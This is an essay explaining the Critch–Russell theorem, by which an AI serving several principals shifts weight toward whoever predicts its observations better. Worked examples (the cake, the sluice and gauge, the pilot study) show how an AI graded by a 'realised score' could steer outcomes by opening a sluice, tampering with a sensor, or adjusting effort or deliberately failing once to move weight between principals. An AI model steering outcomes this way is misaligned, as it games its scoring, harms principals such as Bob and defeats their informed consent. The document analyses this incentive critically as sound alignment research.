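# An AI's Incentive to Steer Which Principal's Beliefs Prove Right

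## Why would an AI give more weight to the principal who predicts better?

An AI system can act for several people or organisations at once. A couple may share a household robot, and two governments may prefer to build one powerful system together instead of racing to build one each. Such parties will want different things and will usually disagree about facts. Suppose they choose a plan for the AI that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another, with each party judging the plan by its own initial beliefs. According to a 2017 theorem, an AI that follows such a plan gives more and more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes.

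An AI that acts in the world influences what it observes. Under some versions of this arrangement, it could therefore gain by making one principal's predictions come true, if that principal's wishes are easier to fulfil. Whether it would gain depends on exactly how the weights enter its objective, and thus on where the weights come from.

A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. Each principal has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes more. Each also has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, about what the world is like and how it will respond to the AI. A principal's *expected utility* from a plan is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the principal gives that outcome. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by ten, her preferences stay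 the same, so how much weight she gets means little until everyone has agreed on a scale.

A *policy* specifies what the AI does after every series of observations it might make. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would give one principal a higher expected utility without giving another a lower one. This is a weak requirement because, as Andrew Critch points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), even a policy that serves one principal and disregards the other meets it.

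Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed how to combine the preferences of principals who agree about the facts. He assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does so too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. He derived that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For two principals, Alice and Bob, the sum is w_A U_A + w_B U_B, and the weights stay fixed. An AI that followed this rule would use the shared beliefs to forecast the results of each action, then take the action with the highest weighted sum. Nothing it observed would change how much weight it gave Alice relative to Bob.

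The answer fails without shared beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a line of results, going back to Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, showing that a group that adds up its members' utilities in Harsanyi's way can honour their unanimous preferences only if they all assign the same probabilities.

### The cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the failure with a cake that Alice and Bob are about to receive. A robot they own will either give one of them the whole cake or split it equally between them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

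If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both therefore prefer the bet to sharing, even though the second half of the cake adds only 10 for either of them, compared with 20 for the first. If a coin toss that both thought fair decided who got the cake, each would expect 15 and prefer to share, so the bet appeals to them only because they disagree about the color.

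A robot with fixed weights would not carry out this bet. Suppose it gives Alice's utility the weight r and Bob's the weight 1 − r, and looks at the cake before deciding. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), and giving each of them half scores 20. The cake's colour doesn't affect any of these scores, so it gives the robot no reason to choose one division over another.

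| Weight on Alice (r) | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Tie between whole cake to Bob and halves | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Halves | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Tie between whole cake to Alice and halves | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| *The bet, for comparison* | *Whole cake to whoever named the colour* | *27* | *27* |

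Every fixed weight leaves at least one of Alice and Bob with 20 or less, compared with the 27 that each expects from the bet. This is true even when two options tie and the robot could let the colour decide between them. At r = 1/3, it might halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one, but giving Alice the whole cake is never among the tied options, so she cannot get above 20. The same is true for Bob at r = 2/3.

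### Weights that move

The bet does have weights behind it, only they change when the robot sees the cake. To find them, go back to the moment before the cake arrives and let the AI choose a whole policy at once. It maximises

w_A × (Alice's expected utility, by Alice's beliefs) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility, by Bob's beliefs).

The *starting weights*, w_A and w_B, are the shares of priority that the principals agree on before the AI acts. The *exact rule* is to maximise the sum of the principals' expected utilities, each computed with that principal's own beliefs and multiplied by that principal's starting weight.

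With starting weights of 0.5 each, Alice's utility from a red cake is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the sum, and her utility from a green cake by 0.05. Bob's factors are reversed. The AI can decide what to do with a red cake separately from what to do with a green one, so it can group the terms by colour. If the cake is red, the weights are 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Alice's 0.9 is above the table's threshold of 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob has the weight of 0.9 and gets the whole cake, so the exact rule produces the same result as the bet.

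These numbers are the *shifting weights*. Each is a principal's starting weight multiplied by the probability that principal gave to what the AI observed, then rescaled so the weights sum to one. They produce only as much betting as the disagreement justifies. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would cut it in half. Alice would agree with that choice, since a 60% chance of a whole cake is worth 18 to her and a certain half is worth 20. Unequal starting weights make the bet favor one principal. With the original beliefs and a starting weight of 0.85 on Alice, she still gets all of a red cake, but a green cake raises Bob's weight only to about 0.61, so the robot cuts it in half. Alice then expects 29 and Bob 18.

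Critch and Russell prove the general version, for an AI that goes on observing and acting over many steps. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights such that, at every step, the AI picks the action that maximises the sum over all principals j of

w_j × P_j(observations so far | do(actions so far)) × E_j[U_j | history, next action].

The last factor is what principal j expects to get from here on, by j's own beliefs, given everything the AI has seen and done and assuming it follows the policy afterwards. The middle factor measures how well j predicted the observations. When all principals hold the same beliefs, the middle factor is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed sum. Every probability in the formula comes from a principal's beliefs, so the AI needs no forecast of its own to apply it. If a principal's starting weight is zero, ties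 need care, because the formula doesn't stop the AI from wasting things that only that principal wants.

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It distinguishes predicting what the AI will choose from predicting how the world will respond once the AI has chosen. The middle factor is the product of principal j's probabilities for the initial state of the world, for each observation in a given state, and for each new state after a given action, summed over all the states the world might have passed through. It deliberately omits the probability that the AI would choose those actions. Critch interprets the result as the probability of the observations if the AI had been set in advance to take exactly this sequence of actions, whatever happened.

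Suppose a household robot switches on the heating and then reads 20 degrees on the thermometer. Alice's weight rises or falls depending on the probability she gave to that reading if the robot switched on the heating. It does not matter whether she expected the robot to do so. The probability a principal gives to an observation, given a specified action by the AI, is a *conditional forecast*.

### The hidden coin

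In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The AI may pick at random between several policies at the outset and then stick with its pick, so the points fill a polygon without dents. Any point on the polygon's outer edge, where neither person can gain unless the other loses, maximizes some weighted sum of the two coordinates. Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the ones that satisfy the exact rule for some choice of starting weights.

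In an imaginary set-up, someone flips a coin before anything else happens, and it lands on "Alice" with probability w_A and on "Bob" with probability w_B. The world then works the way the named person believes, and the AI's payoff is that person's utility. The AI never sees the coin. Its expected payoff is w_A times Alice's expected utility by her beliefs plus w_B times Bob's by his, which is the same quantity that the exact rule maximises. Serving two people who disagree has therefore become an ordinary decision problem, with one set of probabilities and one payoff.

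By Bellman's principle of optimality, a single decision-maker does best by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest expected payoff given what it has observed so far. Those observations are also evidence about how the imaginary coin landed. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the simplest version of this step: by Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on principal j is proportional to w_j × P_j(observations | do(actions)). The AI's shifting weights on the principals are these updated probabilities.

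Critch describes the coin as a fiction that ties "is" to "ought", in which either Alice is right about the world and her goals ought to be pursued, or Bob is right and his ought to be. Taken literally, this is confused, because a good guess about cake colours does not make anyone's wishes more worthy. But neither the principals nor the AI have to believe it. A Pareto-optimal AI will behave as if it were true even if Alice and Bob keep their beliefs entirely separate from their values.

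The coin example also shows why the older impossibility results don't apply to the exact rule. They apply to a group that has one probability for each event and one fixed ranking of outcomes, and an AI following the exact rule has no fixed ranking. Whether it ranks "Alice gets the cake" above "Bob gets the cake" depends on the colour, which neither Alice nor Bob cares about.

### A bet at every step

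Critch interprets the AI as a device for settling bets between its principals. After each observation, it shifts priority from the principal who thought that observation less likely to the one who thought it more likely, by enough that no further bet would appeal to both. These shifts compound over time. If Alice and Bob had the same disagreement about a new cake every day, three red cakes in a row would take them from even weights to odds of 729 to 1.

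Desai and colleagues observed this in a small simulation. An agent moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake, with a separate goal square for each principal. One principal believes that every move succeeds, while the other believes that the ice is slippery and that moves fail with probability 0.2. When the researchers made every move succeed, the agent first headed for the goal of the principal who believed in slippery ice, then turned towards the other goal after eight successful moves. Each success cut the relative weight of the principal who believed in slippery ice by a fifth, so eight successes shifted the ratio of the weights about sixfold. When the ice really was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move, and the principal who had ruled out slipping immediately and permanently lost all weight.

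The researchers also estimated what the losing principal expected at each point, by running 100 simulations from every position under that principal's beliefs. The principal who believed the ice was slippery stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then those expectations dropped sharply. A real partner might want to leave the arrangement at that point. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but it is weak evidence about AI systems because it gives no indication of whether a trained system would come to behave this way. In the public reviews from NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one referee objected to the phrase "reinforcement learning" because the agent computed its moves from models it already had and learned nothing from reward.

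Economists had already found the same arithmetic in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, which traders last depends only on their beliefs and how patient they are. In their companion draft, *The Market Organism* (2006), the planner maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated from that trader's own beliefs, which is the same as the exact rule. In the draft's leading example, the ratio between two traders' shares of wealth is multiplied each period by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, so wealth shares change in the same way that probabilities do under Bayes' rule.

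The market case also shows that "predicts better" means better than the other parties, who may all be wrong. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, two traders start with equal shares and trade for 100 periods. When outcomes came from the first trader's distribution, that trader's average share ended at 1.000. When a fair coin toss each period chose between the two traders' distributions, both traders were wrong, but the first still ended with 0.922 on average because that trader's beliefs were closer to the mixture. The traders in these models cannot influence the outcomes, but an AI often can influence what it observes.

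### Why accept such a deal, and who loses by it

Critch has a practical reason to care about Pareto optimality. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he explained that each party to a negotiation has something it will do if the talks fail. If the proposed plan misses a chance to help one party without hurting the other, it may needlessly be worth less to that party than its fallback, and the party will leave. For example, if Bob has another offer worth 25 to him, he will turn down half a cake but accept the bet.

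If rival AI developers can't agree on a shared system, they can build separate ones, perhaps in a race that leaves less time for safety. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Critch's result, argues that developers hold very different beliefs about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and that a joint policy that accounts for those differences could look better to each of them than either racing or a simple compromise. The argument is plausible, but no developers have yet negotiated on this basis. A NIPS referee doubted that people would, writing that in practice they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side.

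Critch does not recommend the rule. He told Filan that the result is "not normative" because it only describes what Pareto optimality requires, and he thinks that applying it could cause a lot of harm. The AI settles a small bet at every step, so a principal who starts out with badly mistaken beliefs keeps losing bets, and loses a little more say over what the AI does each time. He worried most that somebody might simply implement the formula. Everyone would gladly agree to it, because the deal looks excellent by each person's own beliefs, but some of them would end up with almost nothing. He sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and said he did not know the right balance.

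The cake example supports the objection, because the bet leaves one person with a whole cake and the other with none, for a total utility of 30, where sharing would have given 40. Also, no onlooker with a single opinion about the colour could agree that both of them gain. The bet beats sharing for Alice only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if the chance of green is above 2/3, which cannot both be true. Economists call it spurious unanimity when everybody favours a plan for reasons that cannot all be true. Someone who thinks such agreement deserves no respect will reject the demand for Pareto optimality, and with it the argument for shifting the weights. One could then keep the weights fixed, but that would mean giving up deals like the bet.

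Filan partly defended this by arguing that stock markets also reward those who know more, that most people seem to tolerate them, and that someone who knows little can do reasonably well by buying an index fund. Critch, who once worked in finance, was unconvinced. He pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests and to how good predictors gain resources that help them predict even better. The index fund also has no obvious counterpart under the exact rule. A principal could protect its weight only by adopting the other side's forecasts, which would leave the two sides with nothing to bet on.

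How unfair the arrangement is depends largely on why the principals disagree. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs, have had every chance to learn from them, and still differ. They call this assumption critical. A principal who loses under these conditions has at least lost a bet they made knowingly. But in the interview with Filan, Critch doubted that people ever quite reach that state. In his experience, when a disagreement seems to persist, talking longer always reveals a confusion over words or a difference in information that neither side had noticed.

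Critch's example of a bad deal was the podcast recording he and Filan were making. Suppose Critch agrees to use a recording service because he assumes that it respects privacy, while Filan knows that it does not. Critch is then worse off because of a false belief that Filan could have corrected in one sentence. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of hidden information, but it is common in real negotiations. This is why Critch would like to see ways for the parties to share what they know, perhaps in return for some weight, before any AI starts to settle their bets.

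## How can an AI gain by deciding whose prediction comes true?

Suppose Alice and Bob share an AI that will fund one of two projects. Alice's project is worth 10 to her and nothing to Bob, while Bob's is worth 2 to him and nothing to her. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. Before choosing, the AI reads a river gauge that will show either "high" or "low". Alice thinks "high" is 90% likely, and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. The AI's *own forecast*, meaning its probabilities for what will happen, may differ from every principal's. Here the AI thinks "high" is 50% likely.

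The AI also controls a sluice upstream of the gauge. If it opens the sluice, the gauge will show "high" with 99% probability, but Alice and Bob will each lose 1, because the water comes from a reservoir they both use. Neither considered the sluice when forecasting, so Alice's probability for "high" stays at 90% and Bob's at 10% even if the AI opens it. This is the *sluice example*.

### The arithmetic

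Suppose the developers grade the AI by its *realised score*, the sum of the principals' actual utilities, each multiplied by that principal's final weight. The AI estimates this score using its own forecast. A developer could easily choose this measure because it seems to apply the theorem directly, by letting observations move the weights and then measuring how much the AI did for the people who hold them. The exact rule instead calculates each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs, and it may or may not reward the same behaviour.

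If the gauge shows "high", the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Funding Alice's project then scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and funding Bob's scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the AI funds Alice's. If the gauge shows "low", the weights become 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. Funding Alice's project then scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and funding Bob's scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the AI funds Bob's. A high reading is therefore worth 9 to the AI, and a low reading is worth 1.8.

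If the AI leaves the river alone, it expects a score of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.4. If it opens the sluice, it expects 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1.8 = 8.928 before subtracting what Alice and Bob lose. Each loses 1, and their weights sum to one, so the score falls by exactly 1, to about 7.93. The AI therefore opens the sluice, and would do so as long as each principal lost less than about 3.53, the difference between 8.928 and 5.4. This is an example of *steering*, which means acting, or choosing observations, to move the shifting weights toward a particular principal.

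By the AI's own forecast, opening the sluice instead of leaving the river alone lowers Bob's expected utility from 0.5 × 2 = 1 to 0.01 × 2 − 1 = −0.98 and raises Alice's from 5 to 8.9.

The AI could have helped Alice without opening the sluice and hurting Bob. If it had left the river alone and funded her project whatever the gauge showed, Alice would have got 10 and Bob 0, which is better for both of them than the result with the sluice open. But the realised score of that plan is only 5, because after a low reading Alice's 10 counts for just 1. Opening the sluice gains the AI only a larger weight on a benefit it could have delivered anyway. An AI with fixed, equal weights would fund Alice's project and leave the river alone.

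### What the incentive depends on

The net gain from opening the sluice is

(0.99 − 0.5) × (9 − 1.8) − 1 = 2.528.

The first bracket is how far the AI can move the probability of a high reading. The second is how much more a high reading is worth to the AI than a low one, and the last term is the cost. Each row of the table changes the value of Bob's project, the two principals' forecasts or the AI's forecast, and keeps the rest of the example the same.

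| Change to the example | Score after "high" | Score after "low" | Highest cost per principal the AI would accept | Opens the sluice at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.8 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Bob's project is worth 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.92 | Yes |
| Bob's project is worth 6 | 9 | 5.4 | 1.76 | Yes |
| Bob's project is worth 8 | 9 | 7.2 | 0.88 | No |
| Bob's project is worth 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | No |
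| Alice says 60%, Bob says 40% | 6 | 4 | 0.98 | No |
| Alice and Bob both say 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| The AI's own forecast is 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 6.41 | Yes |
| The AI's own forecast is 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.65 | No |

The AI has this incentive only if Alice and Bob make different forecasts, because the reading cannot move the weights when their forecasts match. Their projects must also differ in value, or the AI gains nothing from moving the weights. If steering uses up 1 unit of value, the AI still gains overall as long as Bob's project is worth less than about 7.7, so the gap can be much smaller than 10 to 2.

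When Bob's project is worth only 1, the AI funds Alice's project after either reading. Opening the sluice then doesn't change who gets the money, yet the AI would give up even more to open it than before, because a high reading raises the score for the same grant from 1 to 9.

The rows for the AI's own forecast are the most worrying. Suppose the AI agrees with Bob that "high" is only 10% likely. If it left the river alone, Bob would probably be proved right, and the AI would expect a score of only 2.52. Using the sluice would raise that score by more than in any other row, but by the AI's own forecast it would also lower Bob's expected utility from 1.8 to −0.98. If the AI agrees with Alice instead, it has less to gain by intervening, because the outcome it prefers is already likely. The AI therefore has the strongest incentive to overturn a forecast when it believes the forecast is correct,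 provided that it scores less by serving the person who made it than by serving the other principal.

The AI's incentive to steer also depends on who bears the loss, because steering reduces Bob's weight and therefore how much harm to him counts. Alice and Bob lose the same amount in the example, but suppose the water came entirely out of Bob's supply. His loss would count at his final weight, which averages 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 with the sluice open, so a loss of 1 to Bob would take only about 0.11 off the score. The AI would open the sluice even if Bob lost almost 33, more than sixteen times the value of his project. If Alice alone bore the loss, the AI would open it only if she lost less than about 4.

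### Is Alice really easier to please?

The AI steers toward Alice because, on the scale it uses, it can raise her utility a lot while giving up little. How easy each of them looks to satisfy therefore depends on how one lines up Alice's scale with Bob's.

If all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by five, his project is worth 10 and an open sluice lowers his utility by 5. A high reading and a low reading then both score 9, so the AI has no reason to steer. If the multiplier is ten, a low reading scores 18, so the AI would look for a way to lower the river instead. Only the scale of Bob's utilities differs between these cases.

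The formula that Critch and Russell derived multiplies each utility by a starting weight, so multiplying Bob's utilities by five has the same effect as giving him five times Alice's starting weight. The two changes affect the realised score differently, because the weights have to sum to one again after the reading. If Bob starts with 5/6 and Alice with 1/6, and the utilities stay at 10 and 2, a high reading scores about 6.43 and a low one about 1.96. The AI would still sacrifice up to about 2.19 utility per principal to steer. Multiplying Bob's relative weight by five therefore only shrinks the incentive, while multiplying his utilities by five removes it.

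The zero point of the scale also matters. Adding 10 to each of Bob's utilities gives him 10 without his project and 12 with it. This doesn't change what he would choose, and the AI still funds the same project after each reading. But a high reading now scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 and a low one scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the AI leaves the sluice alone. Bob's utility is now high before the AI does anything, so the AI raises its score by giving him more weight.

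Reasonable ways of matching the two scales give different results. One method counts getting one's own project as 1 for each person, which makes Alice and Bob equals and removes the incentive here. Another runs both scales from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best thing each person can imagine. If Alice's project gives her everything she wants and Bob's gets him a fifth of the way, they score 10 and 2, which restores the original numbers and the incentive to steer. We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's choices which method is right, because those choices fit any of these scales equally well. Even a careful match may not last, because if the AI later gets much better at delivering what Alice wants, she becomes easy to satisfy again.

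### The river, the gauge and the effort

A related problem arises in forecasting. A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled an expert whose prediction changes the true probability of the event, and found that even proper scoring rules can then reward the expert for manipulating the world. Forecasters may also act on events directly after making a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied how to pay people without giving them a reason to do so. Experts may also have other interests in the outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls the assumption that they care only about their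 fee "patently false" in many real uses.

In all of this work, the forecaster has the motive to interfere. In the sluice example, Alice and Bob make the forecasts, but the AI interferes. It gains because their forecasts determine how its work counts, not because it is rewarded for being right.

Opening the sluice changes the event itself. Political candidates who bet on their own races can also change the event, since they can guarantee a defeat by dropping out. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years for trading on his own candidacy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*. There is no suggestion that he changed the result, but Kalshi punished him because he bet on something he could influence.

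The AI could also tamper with the gauge instead of the river. The shifting weights depend on what the AI observes, so a false reading moves them as far as a true one. In Critch's original version of the cake example, Alice and Bob agree about the cake and disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will show it with a red or a green tint. The robot could therefore decide whose prediction comes true with a coloured lamp. If the AI could make the gauge show "high" with the same 99% probability and without making anybody worse off, its expected score would be 8.93, one point higher than with the sluice.

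People have done this to real gauges. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, describes a fraud against a federal insurance programme that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers tampered with rain gauges so they would record too little rain. They covered some with farm equipment, and Esch also filled gauges with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over their rain-collecting buckets. Both pleaded guilty. They went to prison for two and six months and agreed to pay over $6.5 million between them.

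A suspected case in Paris is closer to the sluice example because it involved a bet. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an anonymous trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit on April 15, and made a $21,398 profit. The betting site settled such bets using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area did. Users of online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the French weather service filed a formal complaint about tampering. Police were still investigating in late April 2026, so the spike may have another explanation.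 The site has since switched to a sensor at a different airport.

A third way to steer, which requires no sabotage, is to work harder on a task when Alice and Bob disagree about whether it will succeed. In this example, a pilot study takes the place of the river gauge, and Alice gives it a 90% chance of success while Bob gives it 10%. With ordinary effort it succeeds half the time. Extra effort raises that to 99% but leaves each principal worse off by 1. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the AI works harder, which would look like diligence to anyone who checked on it.

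In the frozen lake simulation by Desai and colleagues, the agent had no control over how slippery the ice was. But suppose an agent could choose how carefully to step, and neither principal had accounted for this. It could then shift the weights toward one principal by stepping carefully several times in a row, or toward the other by deliberately slipping once. If one principal has ruled out failure, an AI can easily shift the weights toward the other by doing a bad job once.

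Alice and Bob would also find it harder to account for the AI's effort in their forecasts than for the position of a sluice. Each could say what they expect if the sluice is open and if it is shut. But care and attention come in degrees, and the principals may have no way of telling afterwards how much the AI applied.

### What did Bob agree to?

Bob had a good reason to let the gauge decide. If the plan funds Alice's project after "high" and his after "low", Bob expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by his own beliefs, and Alice expects 9 by hers. With a fair coin toss for the money, Bob would have expected 1 and Alice 5. Both therefore prefer to bet on the river, just as both preferred to bet on the cake.

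One could argue that Bob has no complaint when he loses, because people are free to accept bets that go badly for them. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of the policy they select, and a policy specifies everything the AI will do, including whether it opens the sluice. Bob could have asked what the AI controls, demanded a larger starting weight, or refused.

But Bob can know the policy without knowing what it will lead to. His forecast ignores the sluice, so he could read "open the sluice" and still think a high reading was only 10% likely. In practice, he may not even have read the policy. People who share a complicated AI are more likely to agree on how to score it than to review every action it might take, and the definition of the realised score doesn't mention a sluice.

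A fairer test of Bob's consent is whether he would still agree if he knew what the AI believes and intends. If he learned that the AI intends to open the sluice, making "high" 99% likely, he would expect −0.98 and would prefer no deal. The bet without steering passes the same test. If Bob learned that the AI thinks "high" is 50% likely, and came to agree, he would still expect 1. He would be less keen on the bet, but he would have no reason to refuse it if his alternative was worth nothing.

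Betting exchanges bar customers from betting on outcomes they can influence. Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z), as quoted in the law firm Lowenstein's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*, excludes any trader who is a "decision maker" or has "any influence, directly or indirectly" on the outcome. The candidate whom Kalshi fined admitted knowing his trades were improper, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), which reproduces a notice from the US regulator.

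The comparison with an exchange is imperfect. The AI has placed no bet, but it has much the same interest as a bettor because its score is 7.2 higher after one reading than after the other. Alice has placed a bet but has done nothing wrong, so a rule against interference by the principals would not help Bob. The bigger difference is that an exchange can turn insiders away and still have plenty of customers, while an AI that acts in the world has some influence over most of what it observes. If its principals refused to settle any bet it could affect, the weights would hardly ever move, and the principals would lose the deals that made them want shifting weights.

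Whether the AI has fixed the bet probably has to depend on why it acts. Suppose it had to open the sluice to stop a dam from bursting. Bob would lose just as much weight, and he could fairly ask for a forecast that takes the sluice into account, but he could not say that anyone had fixed the bet. In the original example, the AI opens the sluice only because of how a high reading changes the weights. Bob agreed to take his chances with the river, and that doesn't seem to cover an AI that picks the result.

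The argument for steering given here follows from the formula for the realised score, but Critch does not make it. His 2017 paper lists six limitations of his framework, and this incentive is not among them. The closest is the fifth, which is that principals may misreport what they believe or want, for example by exaggerating how good their other options are to get a higher starting weight.

Misreporting and steering do affect each other, though. The rule gives principals a reason to supply a model that explains reality well. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues liked this and thought it removed the problem of cheating, but it does so only if the AI doesn't influence which prediction comes true. When the AI shares Bob's view that "high" is 10% likely, his accurate forecast gives it more reason to open the sluice. Bob would do better to claim falsely that his project is worth 10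 to him, because both readings would then score 9 and the AI would leave the river alone. Alice could then say that hers is worth 20, and the AI would open the sluice again.

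## Does the incentive remain if the AI follows the Pareto-optimal rule exactly?

The incentive does not remain in its simple form. The exact rule ranks policies by what Alice and Bob expect from them, and the AI cannot raise those expectations by making one of their forecasts come true.

In the sluice example, with starting weights of 0.5, if the AI leaves the river alone and lets the gauge reading determine the outcome, Alice expects 9 by her own beliefs and Bob expects 1.8 by his, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.4. Opening the sluice would lower each principal's payoff by 1, and neither expects it to change the gauge reading. Alice would then expect 8 and Bob 0.8, so opening is worth only 4.4 and the AI leaves the sluice shut. Under the exact rule, any such loss is enough to stop the AI from opening the sluice, whereas an AI graded by its realised score would accept a loss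 of up to 3.53 per principal to open it.

The AI believes that opening the sluice makes "high" 99% likely, but the calculation doesn't use that number. Leaving the river alone scores 5.4 under both objectives only because the AI's own forecast of 50% happens to be the average of Alice's 90% and Bob's 10%. If the AI agreed with Bob that "high" was only 10% likely, its expected realised score would fall to 2.52, while the exact rule would still give 5.4.

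Once the gauge gives its reading, the two objectives lead to the same decision. After a "high" reading, both give Alice nine times Bob's weight and fund her project. The objectives differ only before the reading, in how much the AI should want it to be high.

### Why the expected weight stays the same

The hidden coin behind the exact rule explains why the AI has nothing to gain. In that imaginary set-up, the AI doesn't know whether the world works as Alice believes or as Bob believes, so its probability for an observation o after an action a is a weighted average of theirs:

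M(o | a) = w_A × P_A(o | do(a)) + w_B × P_B(o | do(a)).

After the observation, Alice's weight becomes w_A × P_A(o | do(a)) / M(o | a). To find what the AI expects this to be, multiply it by M(o | a) and add up over all possible observations:

Σ_o M(o | a) × [w_A × P_A(o | do(a)) / M(o | a)]
= w_A × Σ_o P_A(o | do(a)) = w_A.

M cancels, and Alice's probabilities sum to one whatever the AI does, so her expected next weight equals her present weight. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. In the sluice example, Alice's weight will be 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability 0.5 under M, so it averages 0.5 whether the sluice is open or shut.

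Alice and Bob each expect their own weight to end up above 0.5. Alice thinks hers will rise to 0.9 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0.1 otherwise, so she expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob expects Alice's weight to be 0.18 and his own to be 0.82. This is why they both like the bet, even though their expectations for Alice's weight average 0.5.

A martingale can still move a long way in a single run. QuantEcon's online lecture *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning* follows a learner who is unsure which of two distributions produces the data. The lecture runs 10,000 simulations of 500 observations each, drawing every observation from the learner's own mixture of the two distributions. When the learner began with a probability of 0.3 on the first distribution, that probability ended at 1 in 29.9% of the runs and at 0 in the rest, so the average hardly moved from 0.3.

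The result depends on drawing the observations from the mixture. If they come from one fixed distribution, as in the real world, the weights drift. In QuantEcon's market example, the first trader's odds against the second more than double in a typical period when the first trader's beliefs are correct, and fall by about 29% when the second trader's are correct. An AI that could switch the world from one distribution to the other could therefore choose which way the weights drift.

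Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found the same dependence in agents that learn what goal to pursue while pursuing it. They call a learning process *riggable* if, given the agent's beliefs about its environment, the agent's actions can change the expected result of the learning. In their example, a child settles on a career by asking one parent. If the child believes the parents agree, choosing whom to ask doesn't change the expected answer. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The rule for learning from the answer is the same in both cases.

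Likewise, the AI can't influence the expected value of the shifting weights under the hidden-coin probabilities, but it can under its own forecast. Under that forecast, opening the sluice raises Alice's expected weight from 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892.

### How the realised score goes wrong

The realised score's shifting weights are the right ones for an AI that expects observations to follow M, but the score averages the results over what really happens or, when the AI is planning ahead, over the AI's own forecast, Q.

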